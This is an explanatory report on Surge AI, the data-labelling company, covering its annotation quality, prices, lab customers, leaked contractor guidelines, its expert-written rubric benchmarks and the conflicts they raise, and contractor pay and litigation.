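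The full study used only Surge contractors. They agreed with one another more often when judging most of the specific behaviours than when rating conversations from 1 to 5 or choosing the better of two. The choices also did worst at detecting differences between chatbots, though they involved whole conversations of about 30 turns, which are harder to compare than two short answers. Still, the same workforce gave more consistent data for some questions than for others. The customer controls the questions, so a supplier can't fix inconsistency caused by them by hiring better people.

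In *DOC*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) used Surge to evaluate a system that writes stories of several thousand words. They chose Surge over Mechanical Turk because they had seen better results with it, though they don't report a controlled comparison. Three contractors compared each pair of passages for coherence, interest and faithfulness to an outline.

Agreement about the stories remained fairly low. The researchers measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Their main comparisons scored between 0.15 and 0.42, while an earlier study of theirs had mostly scored below 0.1. They credit the improvement to both Surge and a more focused task, but the two effects can't be separated. As a rough comparison, the 63% agreement in Anthropic's April dataset would be a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%.

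The two papers also give an idea of price:

| Work | Payment |
|---|---|
| Comparing two chatbot conversations on eight qualities (ABC-Eval) | $1.43 |
| Comparing two story passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words (DOC) | $1.20 |
| Checking whether a passage contains a given event (DOC) | $0.50 |
| Experiment with 20 story writers, managed by Surge (DOC) | $1,000 in total |

The first three prices were meant to pay about $20 an hour, within the range that Surge recommended in 2020. The managed experiment cost far more per hour. The researchers expected each of the 20 writers to spend 30 to 45 minutes, or 10 to 15 hours in total, so they paid $67 to $100 per hour of work. If the writers earned the usual $20 an hour, most of the money went to Surge for building and running the task. Surge annotation cost about $4,000 over the whole project.

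Neither paper supports the "half the cost" claim. In ABC-Eval, Surge contractors earned twice as much per hour as Mechanical Turk workers. Higher-paid work can still cost less per usable label if lower-paid work has to be discarded, but neither paper includes this calculation.

In a preliminary test for DOC, Yang and colleagues asked people whether machine-written stories had a human author. Mechanical Turk workers said yes for 70 to 80% of the stories, and Surge contractors for only 30%. Switching platforms halfway through a project would therefore have made the stories seem far less humanlike, even if the system that wrote them had stayed the same. Anthropic made a similar switch between its April and December papers, and changed the instructions on evasiveness at the same time. The scores within each paper are comparable, but differences between the two papers could come from the models,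 the instructions or the workers.

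## More customers, expert work and little disclosure (2023 to 2026)

Research papers document Surge AI's first work for OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well, but the evidence for the years since 2023 comes mostly from reporters, market analysts and internal files that Surge left publicly accessible online. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, has compiled the fullest account of the business, covering events up to August 2026. Most of the information in that account is second-hand, the weakest of the four grades of evidence that the GSM8K accounts illustrate.

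| Lab | Reported dealings with Surge since 2023 | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work to make Claude sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents accurately | Surge's project files, and a statement by Anthropic |
| Google | A contract that grew to more than $100 million a year | Press and analysts |
| Meta | $150 million of spending in 2024 | Press and analysts |
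| OpenAI | A customer since 2021 that may have left in 2025 | Press and analysts, who disagree |
| Microsoft | A customer, with no details of the work | Lists of clients |

OpenAI's status is the least certain. Contrary Research writes that OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 and kept two competitors, Mercor and Invisible, but a passage about August 2026 in the same profile still seems to count Surge among OpenAI's suppliers. Quartz leaves OpenAI out of its list of Surge's clients, while *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025) includes it. Surge's sales page lists research with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but none with Meta or Microsoft.

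Nguyen and Contrary Research both put Surge's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion. Meta's reported spending would be an eighth of that. Chen says Surge has more than a million contractors, but that number probably includes many people who signed up and did little or no work. Even if Surge had paid its entire 2024 revenue to a million contractors, each would have received $1,200, equal to 48 hours of work that year at $25 an hour, the lowest rate that DataAnnotation advertised in August 2026. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts the number of expert contractors at about 50,000.

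In July 2025, Vinn and Hu (2025) reported in *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* that Surge had hired advisers to raise its first outside money, at a valuation above $15 billion. By September the valuation under discussion was $30 billion, but Surge had announced no completed round by August 2026, according to Contrary Research. It has not published a revenue figure for any year after 2024. Mercor, founded in 2023, had annualized revenue of $2 billion by mid-2026, so Surge may no longer be the largest company in its field.

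### Why rival labs wanted an independent supplier

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI division. OpenAI and Scale's largest customer, Google, then planned to move their work elsewhere. Vinn and Hu report that both companies worried about exposing their research priorities to Meta.

A data supplier learns a lot about a lab's plans. To order preference data, a lab has to describe the behaviour it wants, supply prompts on which its models do badly, and often let contractors talk to an unreleased model. A supplier that receives a sudden order for thousands of worked tax returns can infer that the lab hopes its next model will be better at tax work. Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes, and Scale said that it protected customers' data. But Meta competed with other labs that bought data from Scale, and it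 now owned nearly half the company and employed its former head, who presumably knew a good deal about past orders.

OpenAI probably had other reasons for leaving besides the deal. According to Fortune (2025), it had been winding down its work with Scale for months and was relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor.

Surge had no outside investors, so labs could buy from it without worrying that a rival owned a stake. But it serves many competing labs at once, and they depend on it to keep their projects separate. Meta also became more reliant on Surge. MoneyOval, a finance site, reports that a Meta research group turned to Surge and Mercor for better data despite Meta's stake in Scale. Contrary Research reports that Surge's customers have included the US Army and Air Force, and that it also supplies Chinese labs. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American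 data-labelling companies.

### What Surge tells its contractors

In July 2025, a month after the Scale deal, reporters found that Surge had left some of its instructions open to anyone with the link. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* reproduces part of a Business Insider report on one of these files, a spreadsheet for contractors who were improving Claude. The contractors could use sites including Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, but not The New York Times or Reddit.

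Anthropic replied that a vendor, Surge, had created the list "without our involvement". It said it had learned of the list only that day and could not validate the contents. Surge declined to comment on that point, but said it took data security seriously and restricted documents "where possible". It closed access shortly after Business Insider got in touch. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar, all on the approved list, told Business Insider they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their data for training.

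According to Anthropic, a supplier decided which sources contractors could rely on when training Claude, and Anthropic did not know. In the early projects, by contrast, OpenAI wrote the instructions for GSM8K, and in April 2022 Anthropic's own staff answered contractors' questions every day. The list of websites matters because contractors who check medical claims only against approved sources will tend to share a bias towards answers that agree with those sources.

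*Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), an article in Inc. magazine, describes safety guidelines for contractors who train chatbots. The guidelines, which Surge last updated in July 2024, cover medical advice, sexually explicit content, violence, hate speech and other sensitive subjects. In April 2022, Anthropic had largely let contractors decide for themselves what counted as harmful.

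Neither file lets an outsider check whether a model behaves as the contractors' instructions intended. If Claude cites Reddit in answer to a health question, the contractors may have ignored the list, Surge may have changed it, the preference model may have missed the pattern, or Claude may have picked up the habit from the web pages it first learned from. To find out which happened, a researcher would need the instructions in force at the time, the contractors' recorded choices, and copies of the model from before and after preference training. Anthropic published its instructions and the helpfulness comparisons for the April 2022 assistant, but nothing comparable is public for Surge's later work on Claude.

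Confidentiality agreements with customers keep most such files private, and DataAnnotation's website does not mention Surge by name. Another leak exposed more than 200 pages of rules for the Meta staff and contractors who build the company's chatbots. In response, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called such documents some of the best available guides to how AI systems are likely to behave, and wanted labs to be more open about the decisions behind them. Published rules would at least show what a developer was aiming for, although a model may not have learned to follow them.

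### From choosing answers to writing rubrics

As models improved, comparing two answers became less useful. Most people can tell which of two replies about planning a holiday is more helpful, but few can tell which of two reviews of an investment fund is better, and both reviews may contain the same mistake. A comparison also records only which answer the contractor preferred, unless they write down why.

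Surge now recruits doctors, lawyers and investment bankers, according to Contrary Research. Some write demonstrations, as contractors did for WebGPT. Others write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. Building RL environments uses both skills. These are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task, receives a grade and is adjusted to score higher. Surge had a group dedicated to building them by September 2025 and marketed them as its biggest product by August 2026. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a single year.

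Labs do not usually publish the rubrics they buy, but Surge has published some of its own. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents 130 healthcare and finance tasks that Surge built to test models, of which 100 are public. Each task consists of a short request, a folder of files and a rubric. A professional would take about 14 hours on average to complete a healthcare task and 17 to complete a finance task.

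In one finance task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. The folder holds 13 files. Someone has copied ten share prices by hand from Bloomberg screens, and the price of a company called Nerovexa, 261.200 South African cents, has gone into the accounts as 261.200 rand. A rand is 100 cents, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. The overstatement is 99% of that, or about $25.7 million. The rubric has 20 criteria, including these six, here in shortened form:

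| The memo must... | What the rubric's writer had to decide |
|---|---|
| Identify that the Nerovexa price is in cents | Which error a competent reviewer should catch |
| Put the overstatement at about $25.7 million (anything from $25.5 to $25.9 million will do) | How precise the figure has to be |
| Recommend holding the reports until the position is correct, and not merely until someone confirms the currency | How firm the advice has to be |
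| Identify that a Saudi government bond has a price from the wrong source | Whether smaller breaches of the firm's pricing rules count |
| Not call a correct price for another company, Dravena, an error | Which false alarms to penalise |
| Treat the manual entry of prices as a weakness in the firm's controls | Whether to ask for the cause as well as the error |

Another language model then reads the memo and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the share of criteria met, and an attempt passes only if it meets all 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing problems, worth a net $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. But it missed the Nerovexa error and wrote that it had identified no other reason to delay the reports.

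Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 30 model configurations that Surge tested for the September 2026 launch. It passed 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts.

### Human judgment behind an automatic grader

No person reads the memo, but people made most of the decisions that determine its grade, including the decision to give every criterion equal weight. A memo that finds the overstatement but recommends releasing the reports once someone confirms the currency can lose only one point. It then scores 19 out of 20, the same as a memo that misses only the weakness in the firm's controls. Both would fail under a strict pass mark, but a lab that used the score itself as a training reward would reward them equally, although the first could let a $25.7 million error reach the client.

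Scores also depend heavily on the pass mark. Opus 5.5's healthcare result rises from 24.7% to 62.4% if an attempt needs to meet only 90% of the criteria. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a blog post about a later set of 50 tax tasks, uses a pass mark of 95%, so its best result, 10.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, is not directly comparable with the strict healthcare and finance results.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which was probably trained on contractors' preferences itself, grades the healthcare and finance tasks. It has to cite evidence for every verdict and recalculate figures, which should reduce errors on numerical criteria. Whether a memo "treats" something as a weakness is more open to interpretation. Finley and colleagues do not report how often the grader agrees with human experts. An Anthropic model also ranks first in the results. That is not evidence of favouritism, but regrading a sample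 with another developer's model would have been an easy check.

Rubrics can also hide disagreement. When contractors disagreed over two WebGPT answers, the split appeared in the data, but a rubric's writer and reviewers settle their differences before any model attempts the task. In one healthcare task, a clinician asks for an interpretation of lab results before sending a patient home on the steroid prednisone for apparent Bell's palsy, a form of facial weakness. The chart also records neck pain and slightly slurred speech. To pass, the model must question the diagnosis, advise against the steroid until tests rule out a torn artery or other acute loss of blood flow, and recommend an urgent transfer to a hospital that can treat strokes. The finished rubric would look the same if one reviewer in ten had argued for something less drastic, though most doctors may well agree with it and Surge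 puts every task through three layers of review.

### Benchmarks from a company that sells training data

Surge maintained eight public benchmarks by August 2026, and its website lists benchmarks and training data in the same menu. Contrary Research sees a business opportunity in offering both, because a lab that adopts a Surge benchmark lets Surge define what its models lack, which makes Surge the natural company to sell the missing data. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it cited GDP.pdf, Surge's test of reasoning about professional documents. Anthropic cited the same test and Surge's research mathematics benchmark that month.

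Surge has a conflict of interest because it ranks its customers' models. It stands to earn more if its tests reveal gaps that its experts can fill, and a strict pass mark makes those gaps look larger. It also has a reason to please the customers it ranks. In addition, a lab could buy training tasks written by similar experts in the same style as the benchmark. Its model might then outscore an equally capable rival, and outsiders could not tell why, because neither Surge nor the labs disclose what each lab bought.

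Finley and colleagues give Surge as their affiliation, but their paper has no conflict-of-interest statement. Surge does take some precautions. It has released the 100 public tasks with their rubrics, the grader's instructions and the testing software, so anyone with the money to run the models can check the results on those tasks. Each task contains a unique string of text that helps developers find the task and remove it from training data. Surge also asks developers not to train on the tasks or use them to choose between versions of a model.

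These steps protect well against invented scores, but less well against a self-serving choice of tasks, and they don't address similar tasks that Surge may sell privately. None of this shows that Surge has skewed a result, but its benchmarks would be more convincing if it disclosed which of the ranked developers were customers and whether it had sold them similar tasks.

### Pay, time pressure and the lawsuit

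Contractors' working conditions affect how carefully they can judge. In August 2026, DataAnnotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in fields such as medicine and law. Surge had recommended $18 to $24 an hour in 2020. Customers pay for this through Surge's prices, which Contrary Research reports range from 50% more than competitors charge to ten times as much. Those prices are hard to reconcile with the "half the cost" claim on Surge's sales page.

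Advertised rates do not show how much time people get for a task. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 American data workers from across the industry, whose median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those with a target time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey comes from a labour union and an advocacy group and does not single out Surge, so the percentages may not apply to Surge's contractors. Time pressure could still plausibly make their work less accurate, since Anthropic's contractors in 2022 often preferred answers with dead links, and people in a hurry are even less likely to click on links.

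Surge checks its contractors' work with hidden quizzes, manual review and software. *Surge AI*, a copy of an older Wikipedia entry on the company, mentions criticism of DataAnnotation for cancelling accounts without explanation. Contractors who fear losing their accounts have a reason to pick the answer they think a reviewer expects. If they did, they would agree with one another more often, which would make the data look better than it was.

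A contractor could also paste the task into a chatbot. No public figure seems to exist for how often this happens at Surge. A lab buying preference data would then be paying for a person's opinion but receiving another model's. Hidden quizzes might not catch this, since the chatbot may also answer them correctly.

In May 2025, the Clarkson Law Firm filed a proposed class action against Surge and Chen in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit alleges that Surge misclassified employees as independent contractors, denied them benefits and owes them millions in unpaid wages. Surge has called the suit "without merit". Contrary Research thinks a loss could force Surge to reclassify its workers as employees, which would eliminate most of what it saves by using contractors. No ruling or settlement had become public by November 2026.
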